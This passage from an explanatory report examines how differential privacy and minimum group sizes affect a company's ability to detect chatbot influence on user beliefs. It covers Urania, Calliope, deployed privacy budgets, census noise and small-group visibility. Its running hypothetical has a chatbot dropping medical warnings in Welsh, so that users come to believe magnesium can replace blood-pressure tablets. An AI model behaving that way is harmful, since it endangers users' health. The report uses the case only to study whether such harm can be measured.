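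The system that Cheu and colleagues describe can count either fixed or newly discovered categories. When measuring influence, it needs no threshold to count answers to a fixed yes-or-no question such as "did the user adopt a health claim?", but it does need one to discover which claim people adopted.

### What happened to the topics in Urania

Researchers at Google built Urania to produce Clio-like descriptions with a differential privacy guarantee at every step that uses the conversations. They tested it on LMSYS-1M-Chat, a public collection of a million chatbot conversations, using Gemini 2.0 Flash. For comparison, they built a simplified version of Clio without a formal privacy guarantee.

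Like Clio, Urania first summarises each conversation and embeds the summary. It then groups the summaries with a private form of k-means, which adds noise while finding the cluster centres. Urania never releases which conversations belong to which centre, because that would reveal which conversations were in the data.

Next, Urania adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips clusters whose noisy size is too small. It samples conversations from each remaining cluster, and a model chooses up to five keywords per conversation from a single list of about 200 for the whole dataset. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts and keeps the keywords with the highest noisy counts. A model then writes the cluster's description from those keywords alone.

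The last step uses no privacy budget because of a property called **post-processing**, which means that further work on differentially private results can't weaken the guarantee as long as it doesn't go back to the data. Knop and Liu (2025), in *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use*, stress that Urania's privacy therefore doesn't depend on how well a model removes personal details. A user can't influence the descriptions by hiding instructions in a conversation, because the model that writes them never reads the conversation.

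*Urania* reports separate privacy budgets for clustering and for keywords. Estimating the cluster sizes and building the keyword list each use another 1, so the totals in this table are the sums of all four. Topic coverage is the share of topics from the non-private comparison that software also found in Urania's descriptions.

| Setting, as *Urania* labels it | ε for clustering | ε for keywords | Total ε | Topic coverage | Judges preferring Urania |
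|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low privacy | 10 | 5 | 17 | 0.723 | 62% |
| Low privacy | 8 | 4 | 14 | 0.461 | 65% |
| Medium privacy | 4 | 2 | 8 | 0.271 | 69% |
| High privacy | 2 | 1 | 5 | 0.078 | 64% |

As the privacy setting went from loosest to strictest, the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300, and nine tenths of the covered topics disappeared. Urania covered 90.7% of the topics without any noise, so its reliance on keywords explains little of the loss. The formal privacy guarantee is weak even at the strictest setting, ε = 5, where an attacker's suspicion could grow from 10% to 94% in the worst case.

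Private clustering caused much of the damage. At ε = 1, the noise in a cluster's size, which is a single number, is rarely more than 3. Hiding one conversation's influence on a cluster's centre is much harder, because the centre is a list of hundreds of numbers and the conversation can shift all of them. As the privacy budget shrank, the algorithm found fewer usable centres and put some centres where there were no conversations.

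The noise also made the keywords less reliable. Each conversation can add five keywords, so at the strictest setting the noise in each keyword's count has a standard deviation of about 7. With 200 keywords, at least one is more likely than not to get noise above 23, so a word that nobody used could rank above one that appeared in 20 conversations.

Between the two loosest privacy settings, the number of clusters fell by 11%, but topic coverage fell by 36%. *Urania* suggests that the clustering may systematically exclude certain kinds of conversation, but its evaluation does not show which topics are lost. This is a serious gap for influence research, because if a tenth of a dataset is lost, that tenth might be random or might contain most of the people who changed their minds.

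The other results look much better. Language models that compared the two systems' descriptions preferred Urania's in 62% to 70% of cases across all the versions tested, including some with different keyword lists. Knop and Liu think that frequent, general keywords can make a description more focused. But the models saw only one conversation at a time, with each system's description of it, so their judgments could not take into account the hundreds of missing topics. The descriptions also differed little in quality. When a model scored them separately from 1 to 5, both systems averaged below 1.4.

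Urania's descriptions also stayed close in meaning to those of the non-private comparison system at every setting, with an average similarity of 0.73 to 0.77. This measure matches each private description to the nearest non-private one, so all 300 private descriptions could have a close match even if thousands of non-private ones had none.

*Urania* describes a conversation in which a user asks whether the chatbot speaks Russian, and it says yes and offers to help. The non-private system put the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication". Urania put it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology", perhaps because the keyword list did not include "Russian". If a list of 200 words can miss a major language, it is unlikely to include the name of a rumour or a supplement.

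The researchers also tested privacy directly by making 100 artificial conversations, one about a sensitive medical matter. They ran each system 200 times, leaving the sensitive conversation out of half the runs, then tried to tell from the descriptions whether it had been included. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the attack scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the comparison system. Knop and Liu regard this as evidence that Urania protects privacy significantly better. But with 100 runs of each kind, a score near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.04, so the gap could easily be chance. Urania's total privacy budget in this test was 21, which permits far more leakage than the attack found.

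All of these guarantees are record-level, meaning they cover each conversation separately. *Urania* leaves user-level privacy to future work. It is difficult because the privacy budgets of a user's conversations add up. Even at the strictest setting, the baker's twelve conversations would have a combined budget of 60, which guarantees practically nothing.

### Systems that came after Urania

In October 2026, Google researchers published *CALLIOPE* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that doesn't use embeddings. A model picks keywords for each document, and the system adds noise to the keyword counts and drops keywords whose noisy counts fall below a threshold. A model then proposes topics based on the remaining keywords, the system assigns every document to a topic, and the process repeats within each topic.

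Cohen and colleagues compared Calliope with their own versions of Clio and Urania on six public datasets, such as film reviews and questions to a bank, at ε = 0.1, 1 and 10. Urania's quality dropped sharply at the smaller values of ε, where it could not produce a reasonable number of clusters. Calliope produced fewer, broader topics. Its descriptions also fitted their contents better, in that a model given five summaries from one cluster was more likely to pick out the right description.

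Broader topics still make rare beliefs hard to find. The bank dataset has about 13,000 questions. Suppose the analysis uses two levels of topics, five keywords per question and a total privacy budget of 1, split evenly between the steps. Under the threshold formula above, a keyword would have to appear in about 310 questions. With a total budget of 0.1, it would have to appear in about 3,100, or nearly a quarter of the dataset.

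If no keyword passes, the model proposes topics from its general knowledge. Cohen and colleagues note that the results can still be meaningful, and a list such as "fees", "cards" and "transfers" would suit most banks. But such a list would show only what people would be expected to discuss, so it would omit a belief that nobody had expected.

A fixed list of concepts is an advantage for some studies. Razeghi (2026), in *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation*, points out that Urania finds new clusters each time it runs, so clusters from different months may not match. Razeghi's system instead measures concepts that the researcher has defined in advance without looking at the protected data, so it could follow one concept, such as "user adopts a health claim", from month to month.

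Razeghi also provides user-level privacy. The system gives each conversation weights for the concepts it expresses, adds up the weights for each user, and scales them down if their total exceeds a limit. Suppose the limit is 1, and nine of the baker's conversations are about magnesium and three about flour. The baker then adds 0.75 to magnesium and 0.25 to flour, instead of 9 and 3. The limit bounds the noise no matter how much someone writes, but it also makes rare events in a heavy user's history count for less. If each conversation expressed one concept and the baker adopted a claim in one of the twelve, that event would add only about 0.08 to the count.

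### Budgets in real use

Google has since applied Urania to its own chatbot. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) studied 2.1 million Gemini conversations in which people created or edited images. They sorted these into about 800 clusters, dropped any with fewer than 50 conversations, and asked 21 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the user wanted to change the background. The total privacy budget was at most 0.04.

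At first sight, that leaves almost nothing for each question. Split evenly 21 ways, 0.04 gives each count a budget of 0.0019 and noise with a standard deviation of about 740 conversations, while the average cluster held at most about 2,600. The explanation may be that the conversations were a random sample. If a company draws a share q of all records, keeps secret which ones, and analyses them with a budget of ε, the budget for the full population is only

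ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1)).

If one conversation in a thousand is sampled, a privacy budget of 3.7 within the sample becomes 0.04 for the full set of conversations. The noise would then be about 8 conversations per question, which would hardly affect a cluster of 2,600 conversations but would amount to 16 percentage points in a cluster of 50.

Sampling provides this protection but reduces accuracy, because it discards data. Suppose 40,000 people asked about supplements. If the company samples 400 of them and uses ε = 1, the privacy budget for the full group is 0.017, and the average belief change has an error of about 1 point. Analysing all 40,000 at ε = 0.017 gives the same formal protection with an error of about 0.14 points, but the company would have to pay for a hundred times as much analysis by language models.

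The image study also shows how people can discard unexpected patterns after noise is added. In the recreation category, Tucker-Ray and colleagues kept only the clusters that matched trends they already knew from the press, social media and blogs. This suited a study of viral trends, but the same filter would remove a new belief that had not appeared in those sources.

Another Google system has run on real users' data since at least 2025. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes how a small model sorts transcripts from Google's Recorder app into topics, on hardware that prevents Google's staff from reading them. The published chart used a budget of ε = 1, which Lagzdin and Ramage call user-level. However, according to Cheu and colleagues, the system currently treats each upload from a device as a separate record. The budget therefore covers a whole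 user only if Google schedules only one upload per user. Cheu and colleagues plan to let the system combine several uploads into one protected record.

Budgets elsewhere vary enormously. Except for the two Google studies and the census, the figures below come from Ted's list.

| Use | ε | What the budget protects |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini image study | At most 0.04 | One conversation |
| LinkedIn audience statistics | 0.15 per query, 34.9 per month | One user, for each analyst |
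| Wikipedia page views, since 2023 | 0.72 | One user's activity in a day |
| Google Recorder | 1 | One upload |
| Google Trends, related and trending queries | 2 | One user's use of one query |
| Apple, discovery of new words | 16 | One user's activity in a day |
| US census, 2020 | 19.61 | One person |

The ε values are hard to compare because the guarantees protect different things. Someone who reads Wikipedia every day for a month has a combined ε of up to 21.6, more than the census figure given in *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* (2026). Apple adds noise on each device before collecting any data, which makes its totals much noisier than if it added noise centrally with the same ε.

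Cummings and colleagues conclude that many large deployments have budgets so big that they provide little if any meaningful privacy. Their review came out of a workshop of specialists, several of whom work for companies on this list. *Differential Privacy Configurations Comparative Analysis* (2025) reports that budgets vary more widely in industry than in academic research, and that companies often disclose too little about them.

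OpenAI adds differentially private noise to its ChatGPT statistics, but the download page for *OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) does not state a privacy budget (ε) and refers readers to a separate data dictionary for the methods. Without ε and the protected unit, a reader who sees a category grow from 200 messages to 230 cannot work out how much of the change might be noise. At ε = 1 for each count, a rise of 30 would be far too large to come from noise alone. At ε = 0.1, noise alone would produce a rise or fall of 30 or more about one time in eight.

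## Why small groups lose most

Companies usually apply the same minimum size and the same amount of noise to every group. A small group is less likely to reach the minimum, and the noise is larger relative to its counts. If a company combines everyone's data to avoid these problems, a change in the small group almost disappears from the average.

### When 2% of users change

Suppose a British company can score how confident its chatbot's users are, before and after a conversation, that magnesium can replace blood-pressure tablets. About 2% of users write in Welsh, and the chatbot often leaves out its medical warnings in that language. These users' confidence rises by 10 points on average, while the average for everyone else stays the same. If the changes have a standard deviation of 20 points, the effect size for the Welsh-language users is 0.5.

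For all users together, the average change is

(0.02 × 10) + (0.98 × 0) = 0.2 points,

an effect size of only 0.01. When a study scores the same n people twice, the minimum detectable effect is 2.8 × s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the changes. The company would therefore need (2.8 × 20/0.2)² = 78,400 users to detect the pooled shift. Among Welsh speakers alone, about 32 people would be enough, and a random sample of 1,600 users would contain about that many.

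Even if the company analysed 78,400 users and found the shift, the result would look as if the chatbot had moved everyone by a fifth of a point. Most analysts would ignore an effect that small. The variance of the changes (the square of their standard deviation) is a faint clue, because a group that moves separately raises it by about 0.5%. But detecting that rise would take around 650,000 users, and the analyst would also need to know what the variance would have been without the chatbot.

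Reporting Welsh speakers separately would not help, because a minimum of 50 people would hide a cell of 32. A larger sample helps only if the cells stay large enough. Among 78,400 users, about 1,570 write in Welsh, well above the minimum. If the analyst splits the results by ten regions and four age groups, however, the average Welsh cell has 39 people. A cell of that size would have an 88% chance of revealing the shift, but the company would withhold nearly all of them. The cells for everyone else would average more than 1,900 people.

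With differential privacy, the company could drop the minimum because it knows the list of languages in advance. But the noise affects the smaller group far more. In a sample of 10,000 users, 200 write in Welsh. With changes clipped at 50 points and ε = 0.1, the noise has a standard deviation of 3.5 points in the Welsh average and 0.07 points in the average for the other 9,800 users. The minimum detectable effect rises from 4 points to about 11 for Welsh speakers, slightly more than their actual shift, but only from 0.57 to 0.60 for everyone else.

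### How fast noise grows as groups shrink

Under the Laplace mechanism, the noise in a group's rate is proportional to 1/(εn), because one person can change the rate by 1/n. The noise is therefore a hundred times as large for a group of 100 people as for a group of 10,000. Watson (2026) compares groups of these sizes in *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* but puts the noise at 1/(ε√n), which would make it only ten times as large for the small group. A later equation in the same survey gives the correct value, √2/(εn).

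The table shows both groups at ε = 1, for a true rate of 50%.

| Group size | Noise, in percentage points | Sampling error, in percentage points | Noise divided by sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.014 | 0.5 | 0.028 |
| 100 | 1.4 | 5 | 0.28 |
| Gap | 100 times | 10 times | 10 times |

Watson's tenfold figure is right for the last column, which shows the noise relative to an error that also grows as the group shrinks. As a formula for the noise itself, 1/(ε√n) gives 1 point for the large group and 10 for the small one, which overstates the noise from differential privacy in both groups and understates the difference between them. At ε = 0.1, noise dominates the error in the small group but not in the large one, and the total errors are about 15 points for the small group and 0.5 for the large one.

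### Shifts that cancel

Suppose another 2% of users write in Scottish Gaelic, and the chatbot's unusually strong warnings in that language make them 10 points less sure about magnesium. The pooled change is then zero, so the average would not reveal either shift, however many users were included. The variance rises by 1%, which would take about 157,000 users to detect.

Merging small cells can produce the same result. If a sample contains 32 Welsh speakers and 32 Gaelic speakers, neither group reaches the minimum of 50, so the company might combine them as "other languages". The new cell has 64 people and an average change of about zero. A reader would conclude that the chatbot had no effect on speakers of smaller languages, when it had large but opposite effects on the two groups.

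Effects can also cancel out between groups of different sizes. A 0.2-point drop in certainty among the other 98% of users would cancel out a 10-point rise among Welsh speakers.

### What noise did to the US census

The 2020 US census is probably the best-studied case of noise in statistics about small populations. The Census Bureau added noise to its tables, then adjusted the results so that no count was negative and local figures added up to the totals. Kenny, McCartan and colleagues tested this method on 2010 census data in *Evaluating Bias and Noise Induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's Privacy Protection* (2023). The bureau's older privacy method had left the total population of each area unchanged, so the researchers could measure the new errors exactly.

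The average error in a census block, the smallest area, was 4.9 people, slightly less than the 5.5 by which the bureau estimates it already miscounts the average block. But half of all populated blocks have 23 people or fewer, so an error of five is at least a fifth of their population, compared with about 0.1% of the population in a town of 4,000.

The adjustments also tended to add two or three people to small blocks and remove them from large ones. These errors cancel across the country, but Kenny and colleagues warn that an average bias of zero can hide biases in particular places. Some of the errors recurred when the bureau reran its method with fresh noise, so averaging several runs would not remove them.

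Before the adjustments, counts of Hispanic and multiracial people were especially noisy because each was the sum of several categories with separate noise. Similarly, if a chatbot company added ten noisy topic counts to get a total for Welsh speakers, the total would have about three times as much noise as a single count.

Death rates divide deaths by population, so errors in population counts carry over to them. *Twenty Years of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act Safe Harbor* gives two examples. In McCulloch County, Texas, the death rate for Black residents was 24% lower without differential privacy than with it. In Clarke County, Virginia, the rate for Hispanic residents was 21% higher without it. In both counties, the rate for white residents changed by less than half a percent. These are individual counties, not averages, and the method later improved. *Impacts of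 Census Differential Privacy for Small-Area Disease Mapping* (Li, Coull and colleagues, 2022) examined premature deaths in Massachusetts and found that early versions caused larger errors for Black than for white populations, but that newer versions reduced the problem.

Researchers disagree about whether the noise put minorities at a political disadvantage. *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* (2023) rejects an earlier claim by Kenny and others that the noise led to undercounts of minorities. It argues that a group's share of the local population matters for voting rights, not the percentage error in the group's size. Ordinary undercounting was also a serious problem, since the 2020 census missed a net 4.99% of Hispanic residents. *Understanding and Mitigating the Impacts of Differentially Private Census Data* (2024) reports a correlation of only 0.07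 between a district's population error and its racial homogeneity across 876,800 possible districts for Georgia's state house. However, districts are much larger than blocks, so this is weak evidence about very small groups.

### When noise makes small groups look bigger

Noise can turn a small count negative, and agencies often replace negative counts with zero. This removes some of the downward error but none of the upward error. With Laplace noise at ε = 0.1, a true count of 2 would come out as about 6 on average, while a count of 50 would barely change.

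The extra people can benefit a small group. *Fairness Issues and Mitigations in (Differentially Private) Socio-Demographic Data Processes* (2024) notes that survey planners who rely on such counts would interview more people from minorities and so measure those groups more accurately. *Equity and Privacy* (Pujol and Machanvajjala, 2021) describes a similar effect in simulations of US school funding. With very small privacy budgets, small districts received up to ten times as much money as they should have, while large ones lost up to half. The distortion was smaller at more realistic budgets.

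In a table of belief changes, the same correction could show influence that never happened. If nobody in any of 100 cells had adopted a claim, the published counts at ε = 0.1 would still add up to about 500 people.

Small groups fare worse when a decision depends on reaching a fixed number. In the United States, some minority-language communities receive voting materials in their own language only if they are large enough. Pujol and Machanvajjala report that noise added for privacy rarely affected groups far above the cutoff, but that smaller communities close to it more often lost materials they were entitled to.

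### What happens without noise

In June 2026, the US Department of Commerce banned noise from the Census Bureau's statistics. Privacy researcher Desfontaines explains in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* that the bureau must now make its figures less detailed, for example by reporting on states instead of counties, or withhold them as a last resort. The bureau had developed noise methods since the 1970s so that it could publish more about small places (North Carolina Office of State Budget and Management, 2026). The last redistricting data without noise, from 1980, had much less detail on race and no separate figures for people of voting age (Georgetown Center for Children and Families, *"Data Privacy" Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data*, 2026).

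In *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products"*, the Association of Public Data Users (2026) expects rural and tribal areas to lose the most. Kansas alone has 33 counties with fewer than 4,000 people, and the bureau may struggle to publish even county-level figures for them.

It is unclear how much data will disappear. Census Bureau officials took questions at a conference in August. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* reported that the bureau would withdraw entire datasets, but Hart's *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* (2026) reported from the same session that it would not discontinue any data products.

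### Unequal accuracy in machine learning

Training a model with differential privacy limits how much it can learn from any one person, which makes patterns shared by only a few people harder to learn. Pujol and Machanvajjala describe experiments in which Eugene Bagdasaryan and colleagues made some groups rare in training data consisting of faces, tweets or nature photographs. Private training reduced accuracy most for the rare groups, and the gap grew as the groups shrank or the privacy became stricter. The gap appeared even in the nature photographs, where social differences between groups could not explain it.

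Size is only one factor in how much a group loses. In *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs*, Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues (2026) trained models on public datasets about subjects such as bank customers, medical spending and criminal reoffending. They divided each dataset into four groups by a characteristic such as race or age and by whether the person's actual outcome was favourable. They compared ordinary random forests, which combine many decision trees, with differentially private ones.

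On those three subjects, accuracy fell by 25 to 55 percentage points for people with favourable outcomes and rose by 2 to 14 points for the others. The groups that lost accuracy included socially privileged groups and at least one that the researchers describe as a majority. The results may have split this way because the noisy models predicted the same outcome for almost everyone, which would be right for some groups and wrong for others.

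Overall accuracy can hide differences between groups. Suleymanov and colleagues also tested methods for making models fairer, without differential privacy. Overall accuracy stayed within 3 points of its original level, but accuracy for individual groups moved by as much as 33 points.

An experiment on income data that Watson cites as showing that differential privacy makes models less fair is weak evidence of unequal harm. The gap between two groups in how often the model predicted a high income was 0.136 at ε = 0.1 and 0.131 without privacy. This difference could easily be chance, because the gap without privacy varied by 0.015 between runs. A model trained to be both private and fair had a gap of only 0.048 and lost about one percentage point of accuracy.

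### Separate estimates for each group

Rosenblatt, Stoyanovich and Musco (2024), in *A Simple and Practical Method for Reducing the Disparate Impact*, tested a remedy called stratification. The analyst estimates each group separately, with its own noise, then combines the estimates, weighted by group size. Because the groups don't overlap, this uses no extra privacy budget.

In the sample of 200 Welsh speakers and 9,800 other users, the noise in the Welsh average at ε = 1 would be about 0.35 points, so the 10-point shift would be obvious. The combined average for all users would have noise of 0.010 points instead of 0.007. Both are much smaller than its sampling error of 0.2 points, so the company could see the small group with almost no loss of accuracy in the combined average.

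Rosenblatt and colleagues found much the same in census survey data from New York State. They divided people by combinations of sex, race, age and disability, then estimated averages for measures such as years of schooling. A pooled estimate was badly wrong for most of these groups, while separate estimates were much closer and sometimes improved the estimate of the overall average. Separate estimates worked less well for income, because a few very high values require a wider range and therefore more noise.

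Stratification also needs reliable group sizes from a public source. A company may be able to publish what share of its users write in Welsh, but it has no such figure for people who are lonely or already half-believe a conspiracy theory. The method cannot find an affected group that nobody thought to define.

Policymakers can also allow for the noise when they use noisy figures to make decisions. For school funding, Pujol and Machanvajjala suggest slightly increasing the total budget so that, with high probability, no district receives less than it would have without noise. *A Roadmap for Greater Public Use of Privacy-Sensitive Government Data* (Clifton, Malin and colleagues, 2022) proposes reserving part of a privacy budget for questions about minorities that other methods cannot answer accurately.

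### Should small groups be more visible?

The argument for making small groups more visible starts from the claim that protecting each person equally leaves some groups less visible than others. With a minimum of 50 users per result, a false belief in a sample of 10,000 users must reach 25% of the 200 Welsh speakers before the company can show it, but only 0.5% of the other 9,800 users. Pujol and Machanvajjala give the extreme case of Holikachuk, an Alaskan language with five known speakers. Revealing that someone speaks it would almost identify them, so any method that protects the speakers must hide the language.

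The same rule does not protect everyone equally. Clifton and colleagues note that people with rare illnesses and members of minorities are easier to identify and often have more to lose. In experiments by Suleymanov and colleagues, attackers could also tell more easily whether someone from a small group was in a model's training data, since each person accounts for more of what the model learns about that group. A company that wanted equal risk might need stricter rules for small groups. Clifton and colleagues describe a method that could publish a white person's exact age but only a range of 30 to 50 for a Native American of the same age. This might make the risks more equal, but it would make the smaller group even less visible.

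The next premise is that visibility helps the group. It probably would help the Welsh speakers, because the company could restore the missing warnings. Groups missing from official data may likewise receive too little money or medical attention. But a statistic helps only if someone willing and able to act sees it. The Association of Public Data Users complains that under the ban on noise, the government will still have detailed data that communities cannot see. Detailed statistics can also serve people with other aims. Desfontaines calls it an open secret that political operatives reconstructed individual census records to help draw electoral districts in their own favour. And collecting more data from a minority to improve its statistics means watching its members more closely.

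A finding can also harm a small community without identifying any of its members. In Watson's example, a dataset shows that 99 of 100 people in one postal area smoke. Anyone who knows that Alice lives there can guess that she smokes, and an insurer might act on the guess. Similarly, a newspaper could report that Welsh speakers are easily misled about medicine. If the changes followed a bell curve, about 69% of Welsh speakers would have become surer about magnesium, compared with 50% of other users. This difference is poor evidence about any particular person, but employers or doctors might still treat Welsh speakers as gullible.

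Differential privacy does not prevent this, because the finding would be almost the same if any one Welsh speaker had never used the chatbot. Its defenders can reply that no useful statistic could meet a stricter standard. In 1977, the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that access to a database should reveal nothing about a person that one could not learn without it. Cynthia Dwork later proved, as Watson explains, that any informative publication breaks this rule if the reader has the right background knowledge. The proof is a good reason not to ban every inference about groups, but it does not show that a particular finding is worth the harm it may do.

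Minimum group sizes and noise are poor ways to make that judgement, because they could hide a helpful finding about 40 Welsh speakers but allow a damaging one about 4,000. Clifton and colleagues suggest asking the people affected, through standing advisory councils and trial releases of data. A chatbot company could also report what the chatbot did instead of what the group came to believe. If it reported that the chatbot often omits medical warnings in Welsh, engineers would know what to fix, and the report wouldn't cast doubt on anyone's judgement. But the company would still have to measure beliefs to learn whether the missing warnings had misled anyone.

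## Which effects can still be detected

To learn whether a chatbot has misled anyone, a company needs enough people to distinguish a real change from sampling error and privacy noise. The number depends on the size and shape of the effect. The tables below are worked calculations, not published findings, and hold only under their stated assumptions. Published differentially private tests provide a partial check on these calculations.

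### An average change

Suppose a company has an accurate belief score for each of m people before and after a conversation. It counts each person once, treats m as public and tests a single question that it planned in advance. It clips each change at 2.5 standard deviations and adds Laplace noise to the average. Measured in standard deviations of the changes, the minimum detectable effect is then about

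2.8 × √(1/m + 12.5/(ε²m²)).

Here 1/m represents sampling error, and 12.5/(ε²m²) represents the noise that the Laplace mechanism adds. The factor of 2.8 assumes that errors follow a bell curve. Laplace noise produces extreme values more often, but this hardly matters for a single test, because the factor would be 2.77 if all the error were Laplace noise.

| People (m) | No noise | ε = 1 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 |
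|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 2.0 | None |
| 500 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 2.0 |
| 5,000 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.044 | 0.20 |
| 50,000 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

For 50 people at ε = 0.01, the formula gives an effect of about 20 standard deviations. The results could not show an effect that large, because clipped changes cannot average more than 2.5. The two entries of 2.0 are also slightly too low, because clipping would remove part of a shift that large.

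Turning the formula around gives the number of people needed to detect effects like those in the persuasion experiments.

| Effect size | Experiment with a similar effect | No noise | ε = 1 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Science News, voters hearing from the other side (low end) | 780 | 800 | 1,460 | 10,300 |
| 0.15 | Shen and colleagues, everyday advice | 350 | 360 | 860 | 6,800 |
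| 0.35 | Hackenburg and colleagues, GPT-4o on the day | 64 | 75 | 320 | 2,900 |
| 0.70 | *Just the Facts*, single message | 16 | 24 | 150 | 1,400 |

For one planned question with at least a few hundred people, a privacy budget of ε = 1 barely reduces the ability to detect an effect. Even at ε = 0.01, about 10,000 people would be enough to detect every effect in the table.

These figures apply to a test of whether the average change differs from zero, which does not establish that the chatbot caused the change. If the company adds an equally large control group, each minimum detectable effect rises by a factor of √2. With 500 people in each group and no noise, it rises from 0.13 to 0.18.

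The formula does not work for shifts that cancel, because the average stays at zero. If half the users move up by 0.2 standard deviations and half move down by 0.2, the variance rises by 4%. Detecting that rise takes about 9,800 people, compared with 196 if everyone had moved up by 0.2.

Large changes in a few people also have little effect on an average. If 1% of users move by 2.5 standard deviations and nobody else does, the average moves by only 0.025 standard deviations, and the company needs about 12,500 people to detect it, even without clipping or noise. If the company instead counted the people who rise by more than 2.5 standard deviations, it would need only about 2,400 people, provided that it knows how often such jumps happen by chance.

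### How published tests compare

Researchers have adjusted sample sizes for privacy noise since at least 2009, when Vu and Slavkovic tried it for two standard statistical tests. *Private Hypothesis Testing for Social Sciences* (2022) describes their work as one of the first attempts.

*Balancing the privacy-utility trade-off* (de Fondeville, 2026), from Switzerland's Federal Statistical Office, uses a formula closer to the one above. It also adds the noise variance to the sampling variance, but its noise follows a bell curve and its privacy parameter, μ, is not quite the same as ε. In the paper's main example, where the standard deviation is a quarter of the allowed range, the error formula is the one above with 16 in place of 12.5.

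The paper reports that power hardly changes when μ is 1 or more, for samples of 15, 100 and 500 people. This fairly describes the two larger samples, but with 15 people and a true effect of 0.8 standard deviations, power falls from 78% to 43% at μ = 1 under the paper's own formula. Elsewhere, de Fondeville calculates that keeping the test's reliability within 1% of its level without noise requires a μ of at least 7.9 for 15 people, 0.28 for 100 and 0.048 for 500.

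*Near-Optimal Private Tests for Simple and MLR Hypotheses* (2026) points out that computer scientists often overlook small samples, although they matter a great deal in clinical trials, where each extra participant is expensive.

Existing tests need more people than the formula predicts. *Differentially Private Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing* (2019) describes a test for before-and-after data that ranks people's changes by size instead of averaging them. Its simulations used two sets of scores whose averages were one standard deviation apart. If the two sets were independent, the effect size was about 0.71 on the scale used here.

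| | No noise | ε = 1 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People needed in the simulations | 14 | 32 | about 236 |
| People needed according to the formula | 16 | 24 | 148 |

Part of the gap arises because the published test hides whether one person's record was replaced, while the formula assumes hiding only whether one was added or removed. Replacing a record can change the result more, so hiding it takes more noise.

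With ranking, the company doesn't need to choose a clipping limit or know the standard deviation. The same researchers built a private version of the t-test, the usual test for an average, which uses half its privacy budget to estimate the variance. It needed about twelve times as many people as the ranking test. The formula above avoids this estimate only by assuming that the company already knows the standard deviation.

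*The Test of Tests* (2023) presents a general method for making existing tests private. For an effect of 0.65 standard deviations at ε = 1, the method raised the number of people needed from 20 to 70, while the formula gives 27. A company planning a study of fewer than about a hundred people should therefore expect to need perhaps two or three times as many as the formula gives. With several thousand people at ε = 1, noise makes so little difference that the choice of test matters much less.

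### When a model has to guess what people believe

Logs rarely contain belief scores from before and after a conversation, so a company would usually have to ask a language model to estimate the change. When Shen and colleagues tested this, the models' estimates correlated with the changes participants reported at about 0.3 to 0.5.

If each estimate equals the true change plus an independent random error, and estimates and true changes have a correlation of r, the estimates are 1/r times as spread out as the true changes. The effect size therefore falls to r times its original value, and the number of people needed rises by a factor of 1/r². Without privacy noise, the company would need about 350 people to detect an effect of 0.15 with accurate scores, 1,400 with estimates at a correlation of 0.5, and 3,900 at 0.3. At ε = 1, imperfect estimates increase the number of people needed far more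 than privacy noise does.

Analysing more people would solve this problem only if the errors averaged out to zero. Shen and colleagues found that some models systematically overestimated the size of belief changes and others underestimated it. If a model added 3 points to every upward estimate and nothing to downward ones, a company could analyse a million people whose beliefs had not changed on average and still find a highly significant shift. Comparing two groups scored by the same model would remove some of this bias, but only if the model made the same errors in both.

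### A change in a rare event

Some influence is easier to count than to average, for example when people act on a chatbot's advice and regret it. Take as a starting point the 0.018% of Claude conversations in which Sharma and colleagues found such a case. To detect a change from a rate of p₁ in one period to p₂ in the next, a company needs about

7.84 × (p₁ + p₂)/(p₂ − p₁)²

conversations in each period. This assumes that the company identifies every case correctly, that each conversation comes from a different user, and that it makes only one comparison.

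| Rise in the rate | Conversations needed in each period | Expected cases |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.1 million | 1,650, then 1,810 |
| 25% | 1.6 million | 280, then 350 |
| 50% | 436,000 | 78, then 118 |
| 100% | 131,000 | 24, then 47 |

A fairly small study could detect a doubling. However, both expected counts fall below a minimum of 50, so the company would probably withhold them. The second count has about a one-in-three chance of reaching 50 by luck, but even then there would be no earlier count to compare it with. The company would need about 344,000 conversations in each period to have a 95% chance of publishing the earlier count.

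Two studies as large as the one by Sharma and colleagues, which covered 1.5 million conversations, would have nearly an 80% chance of detecting a 25% rise. But a minimum of 500 conversations, which Appel and colleagues used for request clusters, would hide the counts from both. Detecting a 10% rise would require 9 million conversations in each period, enough for the counts to pass that minimum easily.

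Adding noise can hide less than a minimum count does, because the company can publish a noisy answer to a planned question however small the count is. *Canonical Noise Distributions and Private Hypothesis Tests* (2021) describes a simple test for comparing two such counts, which adds Laplace noise to each and allows for the extra variance. With this test, detecting a doubling takes about 138,000 conversations per period at ε = 1, only 5% more than without noise. It takes 383,000 at ε = 0.1 and 3.2 million at ε = 0.01.

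*Differentially Private Confidence Intervals for Relative Risk and Odds Ratio* (2026) argues that noise matters mainly when counts are small, and that small counts are unreliable even without it.

That argument works at ε = 1 but not at much smaller budgets. At ε = 0.1, the noise variance is 200, so noise adds more error than sampling does to any count below 200. With expected counts of 24 and 47, the chance of detecting the doubling falls from 80% without noise to about 19% with it.

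### When the classifier makes mistakes

A model that looks for rare events will sometimes report one that didn't happen. Suppose it does so in 0.05% of conversations and never misses a real case. If the true rate were 0.018%, the company would measure about 0.068%, and nearly three quarters of the reported cases would be false.

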